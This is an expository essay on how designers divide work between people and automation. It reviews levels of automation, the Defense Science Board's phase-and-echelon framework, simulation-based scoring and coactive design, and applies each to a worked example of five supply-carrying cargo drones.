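Jamieson and Skraaning also report two groups of practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave up on them. Several airlines had written policies that defined the levels for their pilots as a simple scale. The airlines found that pilots switch features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit any such scale, so they rewrote the policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group spent five or six meetings on the levels, but when its speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anybody found them useful, nobody did. The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than this anecdote from one workshop, because they had trained and flown with the levels before abandoning them.

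This objection counts mainly against using a single scale for a whole system. The profile above has separate entries for each function and stage, so it could describe an airliner with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply. If researchers keep adding scales for stages, functions and circumstances, they will eventually have a separate description of every system and no general rule for predicting the next one. Kaber's finer levels have the same problem.

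Another contributor, Christopher Miller, doubted that even a level for each stage could describe a system accurately. His counterexample was an e-mail filter that might delete obvious junk unseen but leave doubtful messages in a folder for its owner to check. No single level for "deciding" covers both. The drones' collision software could behave in the same mixed way if it swerved at once to avoid a nearby drone but prompted the operator about a distant one.

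Defenders of the levels claimed less than the 2000 paper had. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. His simplification combines stage and level into one "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. By this measure, software that recommends a drop point is more automated than software that only marks the hazards. The measure is easier to test than a four-part profile, but it omits some of the detail that the profile was meant to give the designer.

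Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* keeps the level of automation as one design choice among several, alongside what to automate and when. Her larger model also covers attention and the operator's engagement. It addresses what she calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. The level still matters on this view, but a better display might help the drone operator more than moving a decision from level 5 to level 4.

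Sheridan conceded more than either of them. The 2000 paper he had co-written was meant to provide an objective basis for design, but in 2018, as EE World quotes him, he thought a science of function allocation might be unachievable and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Levels of automation don't address some design questions. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and his co-workers had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one agent in charge of the rest, and they found no useful guidance in research on levels. The drone designer faces the same choice, because the operator could give orders to five drones or to one program that runs all five, and either arrangement could have exactly the profile in the table. Another contributor, Neelam Naikar,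 objected that levels describe who does a task but not who *can* do it, which a crew needs to know when the usual performer is busy.

A year later, Kaber sorted the rival methods by when a designer should use them. He placed the original levels at the start, when a team is sketching which divisions of work are feasible. He assigned his more descriptive levels and other methods to detailed design, and methods that examine how people and machines work together to prototype testing. Using the original levels at the start is reasonable, because working through the drone example took no data and still showed that approving a drop point saves time when there is already plenty of it, and that no one can veto a swerve in five seconds. A trial would be needed to find out whether level 3 helps the operator recognise the site.

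### High automation with high human control

All these writers treat automation as something a designer can turn up or down, and the ten levels suggest that the person's control goes down as automation goes up. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that trade-off. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, which cites the US Defense Science Board's 2012 verdict that levels were unproductive as a basis for development plans, puts automation on one axis and human control on another. This gives four combinations:

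| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Surgical robots that let surgeons make finer cuts |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high automation with high human control in complex, poorly understood tasks, and accepts low human control where a person has no time to act. He warns that too much automation and too much human control can both be deadly. In the Boeing 737 MAX, automatic software relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention the software, and the pilots were not trained to override it. To guard against too much human control, aircraft have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

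Shneiderman's criticism is fair to the ten levels but less so to the four-stage model. He says the model still implies that full automation is the goal. But Parasuraman and colleagues tell designers to judge a level of automation by its effects on people, and in the drone example, doing so lowered the level for choosing a drop point. That design already has much of what Shneiderman asks for, since software gathers most of the information and the operator makes the choice. He argues from products and accidents, and his two axes don't include a way to measure how much control a person has.

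For a single decision, more automation does mean less human control. If a drone swerves automatically, the operator didn't decide on that swerve, however good the display. But a task contains many decisions, and software that takes over the fast ones may leave the person more time for the others, so control over the whole task can grow along with automation. In Shneiderman's framework, the swerve itself would belong with the airbags, but the operator could still set the minimum distance between drones before take-off, review the recorded swerves after landing, and widen the distance for the next flight.

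## The view that each function should be divided separately for each mission phase and level of command

The profiles for choosing a drop point and avoiding collisions divide the work by stage of thinking. Neither changes between take-off and landing, and both treat the human side as one operator. A real mission may need a different division in each phase, and the people running it may include a pilot, a section leader and a commander, each with a different job. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a US Defense Science Board task force report, urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy and have designers divide each function separately for each mission phase and each level of command, or echelon.

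The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Robin Murphy and James Shields chaired the task force. Its members included David Woods, who, with Sidney Dekker, had criticized Fitts's list ten years earlier.

### Why the task force rejected levels

The Pentagon had paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy", its name for schemes derived from the ten levels of automation. The task force objected that a system can be at several levels at once. Half an hour into the cargo mission, drone three may be holding its course with no human involvement while the operator flies drone two by hand, so no single level describes the whole system. The mix of levels also changes during the mission, so it makes little sense to design a class of vehicle to stay at one level throughout.

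The task force also criticized the armed services for treating each higher level as the next development milestone. It considered this a misreading of Sheridan, who had offered the levels as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a computer are doing at a given moment. Engineers built the functions that the next level called for, and units then had to add people to do the work those functions left out.

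The first objection does not apply to the four-stage model, and neither did the airlines' complaint about a single scale. The objection about time is more serious, because a designer could repeat the four-stage procedure for each phase, but nothing in it prompts them to. The complaint about ladders concerns a bad use of the levels, which a designer can avoid while still using "level 3" as shorthand for how one decision works.

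Instead of levels, the task force proposed examining every design from three angles: who commands what, what happens when, and what trade-offs the design makes.

### Who is in command of what

Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, list the thinking that people or computers do at each of three echelons:

| Echelon | People | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
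| Vehicle | Pilot, sensor operator | Steering and navigating, running sensors and weapons, detecting faults, managing the radio link |
| Section | Section or team leader | Planning the mission, anticipating failures and replanning, coordinating several vehicles |
| Mission | Commander, executive officer, intelligence analysts, support staff | Assessing the wider situation, planning for different scenarios, dealing with contingencies |

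Designers can assign any of these functions to a person, a computer or both. The task force found that most of the Pentagon's automation was at the vehicle level, where software turned waypoints into a flight path or kept a camera on a target. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although software is well suited to that calculation. Considering each function at all three levels therefore helps designers find work that nobody has thought of automating.

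It can also change a person's job. Small army drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the raw video. The Defense Science Board thought that existing software could let one part-time operator run several of them. The soldier would name a type of object and an area to search, and software would plan a flight path to suit the camera and the terrain, then flag likely finds. The soldier would then be doing a section leader's work instead of a pilot's.

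More capable machines also make coordination between the levels more important. For example, the software on a cargo drone might reroute it around jamming just as battalion staff redirect its load to another platoon. Each change may be sensible, but together they could leave the drone without enough battery to get home. A person or program has to be able to notice that conflict.

### What happens when

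The task force divided a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. During initiation, software can plan the route, prepare contingency plans and handle the take-off. People can also settle in this phase which decisions they are delegating and within what limits. During implementation, many drones already flew from waypoint to waypoint by themselves. The task force wanted software that would also detect failed actions, or changes that had made part of the plan obsolete, and then replan. During termination, software can sort the data collected, fly the vehicle home and land it.

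The Pentagon had put most of its effort into the middle of the mission, mainly into following a planned route when nothing went wrong. The task force found that units were making too little use of proven technology for automatic take-off and landing and for returning to base after losing the radio link.

Three phases are too few for the cargo drones. The implementation phase would cover both transit and delivery, which differ more than any other two phases of that mission. The task force described implementation as the steady-state part, which fits 25 quiet minutes in the air but not three minutes over a landing site near the front. A designer can easily divide the mission into more phases, but handling five drones in different phases at once is harder, because the task force's timeline follows a single mission from start to finish.

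### What the design gives up

The third angle consists of five trade-offs. The task force compared automation to a balloon that expands what a system can do, and warned that neglecting any of these trade-offs could burst the balloon.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness: best performance in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle | Occasional surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised; creeping costs of complexity |
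| Plans: efficiency, or thoroughness | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits | Missed early signs of trouble; hasty replanning that overlooks important constraints |
| Impact: central control, or control spread over many units | Coordination becomes expensive | Underused vehicles; too much or too little trust in them; micromanagement; unnoticed side effects |
| Perspectives: a close view, or a wide one | People have too much data and decide slowly | People work out slowly what they should see at a glance; important changes are hard to find |
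| Responsibility: short-term goals, or long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down | Avoidable friendly-fire harm; failures put down to "human error"; units passing risk or blame to each other |

A route planner for the cargo drones could face the second trade-off. It might save computing time by reusing this morning's jamming map, and so keep sending drones down a corridor that closed an hour ago. The operator would first see a drone drifting and might attribute the drift to a fault in that drone.

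The Defense Science Board illustrated three of the trade-offs with figures from American drone operations. For fitness, planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand rose to 85 patrols, day and night, more than the system was designed for, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. For perspectives, sorting the extra data from the Predator drone required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. For responsibility, the board estimated that handing take-off and landing to the aircraft could cut the cost of operating a Predator by 30 per cent.

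The task force cites no source for these figures, and some support its argument better than others. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 explains why the force needed more people in total, but not why each patrol needed 170, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. It is also not obvious that 5 per cent is too little, since a soldier on foot has no use for most surveillance footage. The figure for take-off and landing is the most useful. If it is roughly right, two short phases accounted for a large part of the cost, and a designer who considered only the hours in between would have missed the easiest saving.

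### Filling in the table for five cargo drones

Suppose battalion staff act as mission commander for the cargo flights, and a small ground crew helps the operator at the launch site. Using the five phases from the example mission and four functions from the three echelons, a designer might arrive at this:

| Phase | Flying (vehicle) | Finding faults (vehicle) | Routes and spacing (section) | Priorities and surprises (mission) |
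|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | Software tests each drone | Software proposes, operator approves | Staff rank the requests and set limits for the software |
| Launch | Software | Software checks readings, crew check the load | Software times the take-offs, operator can delay them | Staff can cancel |
| Transit | Software | Software detects, operator diagnoses | Software reroutes within the limits, operator decides on recalls | Staff redirect a load if a unit moves |
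| Delivery | Operator, who also commits to the landing | Software detects, and interrupts only if the drone must leave at once | Software decides on recalls for the other drones | Staff answer questions about the site |
| Recovery | Software | Software detects, crew inspect after landing | Software orders the landings by remaining battery | Staff decide on a second trip |

In this design, the operator decides on recalls during transit, but software decides while the operator is landing another drone. An operator who is landing drone two is both its pilot and the section leader for the other four, and so holds jobs at two echelons at once. On the mission's timetable, the first drone arrives at minute 25 and the fifth landing ends at minute 44. The operator flies by hand for 15 of those 19 minutes, with four one-minute gaps. Neither Fitts's list nor a profile of levels would have revealed this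 conflict, because neither records who holds which job at which time.

The table also shows links between phases that are far apart. Software can decide on a recall at minute 30 only if the staff and the operator agreed on limits before take-off, such as how much battery a drone must keep in reserve. Delegating a decision to software in the busiest phase therefore adds work in the quietest one, which is usually worthwhile.

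But the task force's framework doesn't determine these entries. Another designer might leave recalls with the operator throughout, because software working from an old plan could turn back a drone carrying water that a platoon badly needs. Each designer could cite one of the five trade-offs, and the framework has no rule for deciding between them. Even with only three choices for each entry (person, software or both), the 19 entries that involve any work allow more than a billion different tables.

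The task force offered the framework as a candidate and a starting point. It wrote that balancing performance against resilience would require a formal measure of brittleness, which the framework lacked. Murphy and Shields asked for new methods of quantifying trade-offs, resilience and coordination overhead.

### Scoring a division of work by simulating it

Some measures already existed. In a NASA-funded project at Georgia Tech from 2006 to 2010, Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh, So-Young Kim and colleagues worked out how to compare ways of dividing the work of a flight deck before anyone builds them. As Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, explains, they collected eight known problems from earlier research and devised measures for each:

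- workload, counted as the number and total duration of the pilot's actions;
- coherency, or how far each party has whole blocks of related work instead of scattered pieces;
- mismatches, where the automation performs a function but the pilot answers for it;
- interruptions by the automation while the pilot is working through a checklist;
- boundary conditions, or how long the automation spends in situations where it cannot meet its targets;
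- adaptation, or whether the division suits a pilot who is planning ahead as well as one who is barely coping;
- stability, measured by the share of actions that the pilot could not foresee or could not time in advance;
- mission performance, which here meant thrust used, time to land and breaches of air traffic restrictions.

The team broke the work down into small actions, each with a duration, a priority, someone to perform it and a time when it was next due. A simulator then ran whichever action was due soonest. When the simulated pilot's workload exceeded a set limit, the simulator delayed or interrupted the least important actions, which were usually checks on the automation.

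Dividing the work also added actions to the list. For instance, if the computer followed the route, the pilot had to confirm that it was heading for the right waypoint. A simulation can count the new work that Dekker and Woods warned about, but only if the modeller includes it.

The test case was a Boeing 747 descending from 31,000 feet to land at Los Angeles. In the highly automated division, air traffic controllers sent instructions directly to the aircraft's computer, a practice no airline used at the time, and the pilot mainly monitored, ran checklists and set the flaps and landing gear. In the mostly automated division, the pilot received the instructions and entered them into the computer. In the mixed division, the computer followed the route across the ground while the pilot chose altitudes and speeds. In the mostly manual division, the pilot chose heading, altitude and speed, though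 the autopilot still carried them out.

The team ran 360 simulated flights. Some were normal. In others, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend too late or changed the route without warning, or there was an unexpected tailwind. The simulated pilots also varied in how far ahead they planned and how many tasks they could handle at once.

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
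|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no effective limit on capacity | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions belonging wholly to one party | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The mixed division gave the pilot the most work, more than in the mostly manual version, because the pilot had to set the controls as there and also check the computer as in the automated versions. In the highly automated version, the pilot performed fewer actions, but they took longer, and the total time did not differ significantly from that in the mostly manual version.

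When the team limited the pilot to three tasks at once, the pilot dropped monitoring first. This affected the highly automated versions most, because the pilot's work in them was mostly monitoring. A division that is safe only if someone keeps checking can therefore fail when that person gets busy, even if the average workload looks acceptable.

No division was best in all conditions. After a late clearance to descend, the aircraft had to lose height quickly, and the two more manual versions broke fewer air traffic restrictions. The two more automated versions spent over 40 per cent longer away from the planned descent path. The more automated versions did better in the tailwind, because the computer adjusted its targets constantly while the pilot did so only at intervals. Both events happened during the same descent, so dividing the work by phase may still be too coarse, since circumstances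 within a phase can matter just as much.

These findings depend heavily on what the modellers built into the simulation. The simulated computer did badly after a late clearance because it had a programmed limit on its rate of descent, and the team assumed that the pilot would not notice the limit and override it, though a real pilot might. No human pilots took part in the comparison, and the team tested the measures by checking whether they detected problems that the team had already found in the literature and built into the model. Johnson reports many of the differences as statistically significant, but this means little when the flights are runs of one model under chosen conditions and not a sample of real flights.

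The manual version's zero in the table also depends on the team's assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for holding heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If the crew keeps that responsibility, as it does on an airliner, each of the four versions has three more mismatches. The ranking stays the same, but the manual version then has three mismatches instead of none.

Even so, simulating the work improves on a list of considerations, because designers who disagree can see exactly where they differ. For example, they may disagree about whether the operator or software should recall a stray cargo drone during delivery. If the operator does it, a drone that leaves its route just as a landing begins may fly on for three minutes before anyone deals with it, covering 2.7 kilometres at 15 metres a second. If diagnosing the problem then takes two minutes, it overruns the one-minute gap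 and delays every later landing by a minute. If software does it, the landings aren't delayed, but the design has one more mismatch, and the operator has to find time to check the recall afterwards. The scores can't establish how many needless recalls are worth accepting to avoid one lost drone. The eight measures have no common unit, so the designer still has to weigh them.

### Asking the people who fly drones

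A unit could also fill in the table by asking experienced operators. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles. Thirteen of them, all from one commercial drone company, rated each task on a chart using a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, once for current practice and once for about 20 years ahead. The chart arranged the tasks by role and by whether they involved detecting a problem, assessing it or deciding what to do.

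In the current version, humans alone performed nearly every function, including all of the mission commander's tasks. The few exceptions were functions such as stabilising a sensor. This agrees with the Defense Science Board's finding about neglected technology. Operators had also devised work-arounds for poor equipment, such as marking starting values on the screen with a dry-erase pen so they could tell when a reading changed. One said it felt as if 90 per cent of training was learning and teaching work-arounds.

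The experts assigned much of the future detecting and assessing for vehicles and sensors to software. They wanted more human involvement in choosing a course of action and in most of the commander's tasks, and still more as events became more critical. The division therefore varied by level of command as well as by stage of thinking, as the task force had recommended.

But the interviewers had steered the experts towards some of this. Before the experts began highlighting, Cook and Smallman told them that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people instead of replacing them. They also described the relative strengths of people and machines, drawing on Fitts's list. After that, the experts were unlikely to give the commander's job to software. The result is better evidence about detection, because the experts already knew they needed help with it. One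 alert on the Reaper drone, for example, warned that the aircraft was not close to its assigned height. Sometimes the aircraft corrected this itself and sometimes the pilot had to act, but the alert was the same in both cases, so the pilot had to search other displays to find out which it was.

The interviews also don't show whether functions should be divided separately for each phase, because the chart covered only the monitoring of a mission already under way, not planning, take-off or landing. Cook and Smallman cited the task force's criticism of rigid levels but still needed a five-step scale so that the experts could mark their answers. They applied it to one task at a time, which avoids most of the task force's objections.

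### What the Pentagon did with the framework

The framework soon became background to the Pentagon's research on autonomy. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing on that research, began with the task force's three angles and its point that neither soldiers nor machines are truly autonomous. The research itself, with a budget of $149 million that year, was organized differently, under four headings: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. These headings are convenient for assigning work to laboratories, but a project on machine perception can succeed without anyone asking who needs the result, in which mission phase, or at what level of command.

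The Defense Science Board (2016) focused its later study of autonomy on trust and grouped the technology by whether it helped a machine sense, decide, act or work in a team. The Board kept the idea that people's roles vary by mission and over time, and extended it to the whole life of a system. People would do most of the initial design, people and machines would share the development, and in some modes of operation the division of work could change during the mission. The Board also cited the 2012 report's finding that command and control of autonomous systems was an unsolved problem.

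The idea of dividing work by phase has lasted better than the framework. The international code for autonomous ships uses phases of a voyage, and the Ukrainian ministry's cargo drones fly themselves until an operator takes over for the last three minutes. The drones' designers may have automated whatever part of the flight software could already handle, rather than comparing the phases and choosing the best division for each. If so, the operator's role is another case of leftover allocation.

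## The view that people and machines should be designed to depend on each other

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel propose that designers start with the person and the machine together, which they call a joint cognitive system, and judge how well the combination copes. Designers who compare abilities, set levels of automation or divide the work by phase instead assign each task to the person or the machine. For the cargo drones, designers using the joint approach would judge whether the operator and the software together get water to the right trench. They would then ask what each needs from the other to do that.

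A sensible division of tasks can still fail if the machine does its own task well but doesn't give people the information they need for theirs. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without showing the crew that it is doing so. The pilots may notice nothing until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over late and unprepared.

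Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that many systems work only because people are resourceful enough to make up for machines that communicate poorly. They want users to be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Klein and colleagues derived a longer list of requirements from the way people work together. People in a joint activity agree, often tacitly, to pursue shared goals and to signal if they are dropping out. They can predict and direct one another, and they maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

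This coordination takes effort. When a critical event appeared on a large shared display during one army exercise, the brigade commander had to call to find out whether a particular staff member had seen it.

### Hard and soft dependencies

Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and others, turned these ideas into a design method. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) begins with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine needs to do something competently alone. A person or machine that lacks part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which the parties make up for such gaps or take opportunities to help each other.

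A dependency is hard if the activity cannot go ahead without help, and soft if help only makes the activity more reliable or efficient. A drone that cannot release its load without a command has a hard dependency on the operator. Its dependency on a soldier's warning of incoming fog is soft, because it could have flown without the warning.

Johnson and his co-authors suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies. In an experiment that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe in *RT4T*, twelve people in teams of various sizes searched rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. About 60 per cent of their communication was about where things were and how far they had got, although they could have finished the task without it. People evidently find such help worth giving, but the experiment doesn't establish how much faster it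 made them.

Meeting one dependency can create another. In an example from *Coactive Design*, a blind person needs a guide dog to navigate, and then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

### From a list of tasks to a list of requirements

Coactive design starts with an ordinary task analysis. The designer breaks the job into steps and writes down the capacities that each step needs. The designer then lists the possible ways to share each step, with one party performing it and the others supporting, and afterwards swaps the roles. Each party gets a colour for each role:

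| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the step fails |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

An orange supporter indicates a hard dependency, and a yellow or green one indicates a soft dependency that the designer may choose to support. For each dependency chosen, the designer works out three kinds of requirement:

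- observability: each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition, the task and the surroundings;
- predictability: each party acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it;
- directability: each party can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The designer tries to provide enough of each, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. The designer then chooses mechanisms that meet the requirements, such as a display or an alarm, and checks the table again, since any mechanism can change the other dependencies.

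Johnson and colleagues illustrate the steps with an earlier robot, built by Terrence Fong, that steered around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could help if the robot reliably asked before going on, the person could see the obstacle, and the answer changed what the robot did. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

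### Landing a drone that the operator can barely see

The same steps apply to a cargo drone's delivery approach over a poor radio link. Suppose the operator has clear video down to 60 metres above the ground, broken video from 60 to 20 metres, and neither video nor control below 20 metres. The soldiers waiting for the load can reach the operator by a separate radio.

| Step | Operator performs | Software supports | Software performs | Operator supports |
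|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the landing place | Yellow: snow or shelling may have changed it | Yellow: marks the expected spot | Yellow: may match the wrong patch of ground | Yellow: corrects the mark |
| Identify people nearby | Yellow: can ask the soldiers | Yellow: points out figures | Orange: detects people, but not whose side they are on | Orange: identifies them |
| Decide whether to land | Yellow: the picture soon goes out of date | Yellow: reports wind and battery | Orange: lacks information about how urgent the load is | Orange: supplies that judgement |
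| Fly the last 20 metres | Red: no video or control | Red: cannot restore the link | Yellow: gusts may upset the landing | Red: no command gets through |
| Confirm the delivery | Orange: sees nothing until the drone climbs | Orange: reports that the load has gone | Yellow: senses the release, but may have the wrong place | Yellow: asks the soldiers |

The fourth row rules out having the operator fly the final minutes by hand, as in the Ukrainian ministry's account. Software has to land the drone, and because nobody can help it below 20 metres, the unit should focus its development effort on that part of the descent or buy a better link. The second and third rows include tasks the drone cannot do without the operator, so it must get the operator's help while it can still communicate. The operator therefore commits to the landing from 60 metres, and the software flies the rest.

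The designer can now write the requirements for the two dependencies that matter most before the descent:

| Dependency | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator identifies people and judges the need (hard) | The operator gets a sharp still picture with the time it was taken; the software can detect that the operator is busy with another drone | The drone waits at 60 metres for a fixed time, and goes home if no answer comes | The operator can order it to land, wait or leave |
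| The operator corrects the landing spot (soft) | The picture shows the spot that the software has chosen | The display shows how far from the spot the drone might come down | The operator can move the spot |

These requirements create new dependencies, as the guide dog did. The drone now needs enough battery to wait. Over a link that carries 40 kilobits a second, a 200-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to arrive, while the drone hovers near the front line. A 50-kilobyte picture takes ten seconds, but the operator may not recognise anyone in it. The designer must also decide what makes the drone break off below 20 metres, and make sure the operator learns this before take-off, because afterwards it will be too late to ask.

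Dividing the work by phase assigned the whole delivery to the operator. This analysis divides the delivery at the height where the link fails, and specifies what the operator and the software must exchange before then. A designer might have reached the same answer without a table, but nothing would have prompted them to consider what information the drone needs about the operator.

### What happened in the robotics competitions

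IHMC used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap. DARPA delayed every signal by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. IHMC accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that the operator could stay involved. It came first of 26 teams, scoring 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39.

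The hose task shows how the method changed the design. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script did not let the operator check it either. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each movement. The operator still had to abandon the script if the hand was misplaced, so the team finally let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

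The operator also needed more than one way to control the arm. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option to control individual joints.

This is good evidence that the design helped in particular emergencies, but weaker evidence that the method produced the win. Every team had the same simulated robot, so better hardware cannot explain the result. IHMC's robot fell twelve times, as often as the runner-up's, so its lead did not come simply from falling less. But the teams differed in their programmers, operators and walking software, and no team built the same system without coactive design. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with their interface features without it.

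The 2015 finals, with real robots, are even harder to interpret. According to The Robot Report, South Korea's KAIST won, IHMC came second by letting an operator take control when the robot got into trouble, and the third-placed team worked in a similar way. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues used the teams' own reports to trace many failures to faulty hardware, software bugs and operators under pressure. An undetected bug contributed to a fall by IHMC's robot on the stairs. All of the top six teams had major operator errors, so greater human involvement can also cause failures.

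Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) compared the interaction methods and results of 20 of the 23 teams in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. Balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was one of several features associated with better performance. This is evidence for the general idea from outside IHMC, but it is a correlation across teams that differed in many other ways. IHMC finished first or second in all three phases of the competition, though Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the schedule left little room for experiments.

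### A controlled test of the premise

The group did run one controlled experiment on the idea behind the method, reported in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012). In it, 24 students collected coloured blocks with a software partner. The partner never made a mistake, but it reported only that it had finished a task. Each student played at four levels of autonomy, from directing the partner's every action to telling it once to achieve the goal.

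As autonomy rose, the students found the partner less demanding but harder to follow. At the highest level, student and partner were more likely to fetch the same colour or get in each other's way, and five of the ten lost blocks were lost at that level. Average completion times were longer at the highest level than at the one below, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Johnson and his co-authors add that 83 per cent of participants were not fastest at the highest level. This is weak support, because with four levels, 75 per cent would not be fastest at the highest one by chance. The experiment supports the warning that autonomy can make a partner harder to follow, but it does not test whether designing for interdependence solves the problem, because it had no condition in which an equally autonomous partner shared what it had found or planned to do.

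### Fourteen rules of thumb

A designer without time for a full analysis could use a checklist. In December 2025, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, published fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, grouped by what a team has to do:

| Function | Heuristics for displays and software |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to notice and tell apart; arrange data so that unusual events form visible patterns |
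| Making sense of events | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the situation; show data beside past values and expectations |
| Adapting | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary; let people take full control; let people do more or less of the work |
| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain how the software generally works; explain its current decision; show its mode and what will change it; make its behaviour predictable; reveal when it has misread the world |

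The last heuristic applies even when the software has not detected its own error. A drone flying without GPS may miscalculate its position and raise no alarm. If the display shows the calculated position on a map beside the camera picture, the operator can notice that the camera shows a river where the map shows a road.

Jalaeian and his co-authors reviewed 120 articles, drew up a list of requirements for machines, and gave it to eight practitioners, who used it to evaluate five designs. After revising the list, they trained thirteen more practitioners, each of whom rated two technologies on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied" and explained the scores. The researchers looked for common themes in the responses and revised the list again.

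This process tested whether people could understand and apply the heuristics, but not whether designs that follow them work better. Jalaeian and colleagues call for evaluations of that question. They do not report how often two practitioners gave the same technology similar scores, which a unit would want to know before relying on one person's review.

Two of the heuristics conflict with the drone mission. One is that people should not have so much to do that they are forced to rely on the automation, but nobody can fly five drones by hand. The other is that people must be able to take full control because they are responsible for the outcome, but the operator has no control in the last 20 metres. The checklist helps identify these conflicts, but it doesn't establish whether the unit should give up the mission, buy a better link or change who is responsible for the landing.

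### Labour, judgement and missing comparisons

Interdependence analysis takes a lot of work. The delivery table has five steps and 20 ratings. If each of the mission's eleven tasks had only two steps, the designer would need 88 ratings, or 352 to cover good and bad links by day and by night. But *Coactive Design* reports that the analysis saved IHMC time during its nine months of preparation, because it showed that the operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't need to write software to do it. A drone unit could begin with the delivery, where mistakes are most serious, and leave the quiet phases until later.

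The ratings also rely on expert judgement, and they go out of date. Johnson and colleagues wrote that hose-recognition software would never be as reliable as the operator, but a designer would now need to test current software before making that prediction. Johnson and colleagues accept that choosing mechanisms will probably remain "more of an art than a science". A unit can replace some of the guesses with measurements by flying fifty landings and counting how many end in the right place.

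*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) also defines interdependence formally. Two actions are interdependent if one agent's action creates a condition that another agent's later action requires, as when one agent passes on an onion that the other needs. Software can count such pairs without an expert's opinion. But the definition fits hard dependencies much better than soft ones, because a warning about fog may improve a flight without being required for it.

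*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, criticises work on interdependence for relying on fixed task boundaries and lacking a mathematical foundation. The first criticism is less fair to coactive design, which deliberately allows several ways of doing a step. Designers still use the method, which guided the operator interfaces in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

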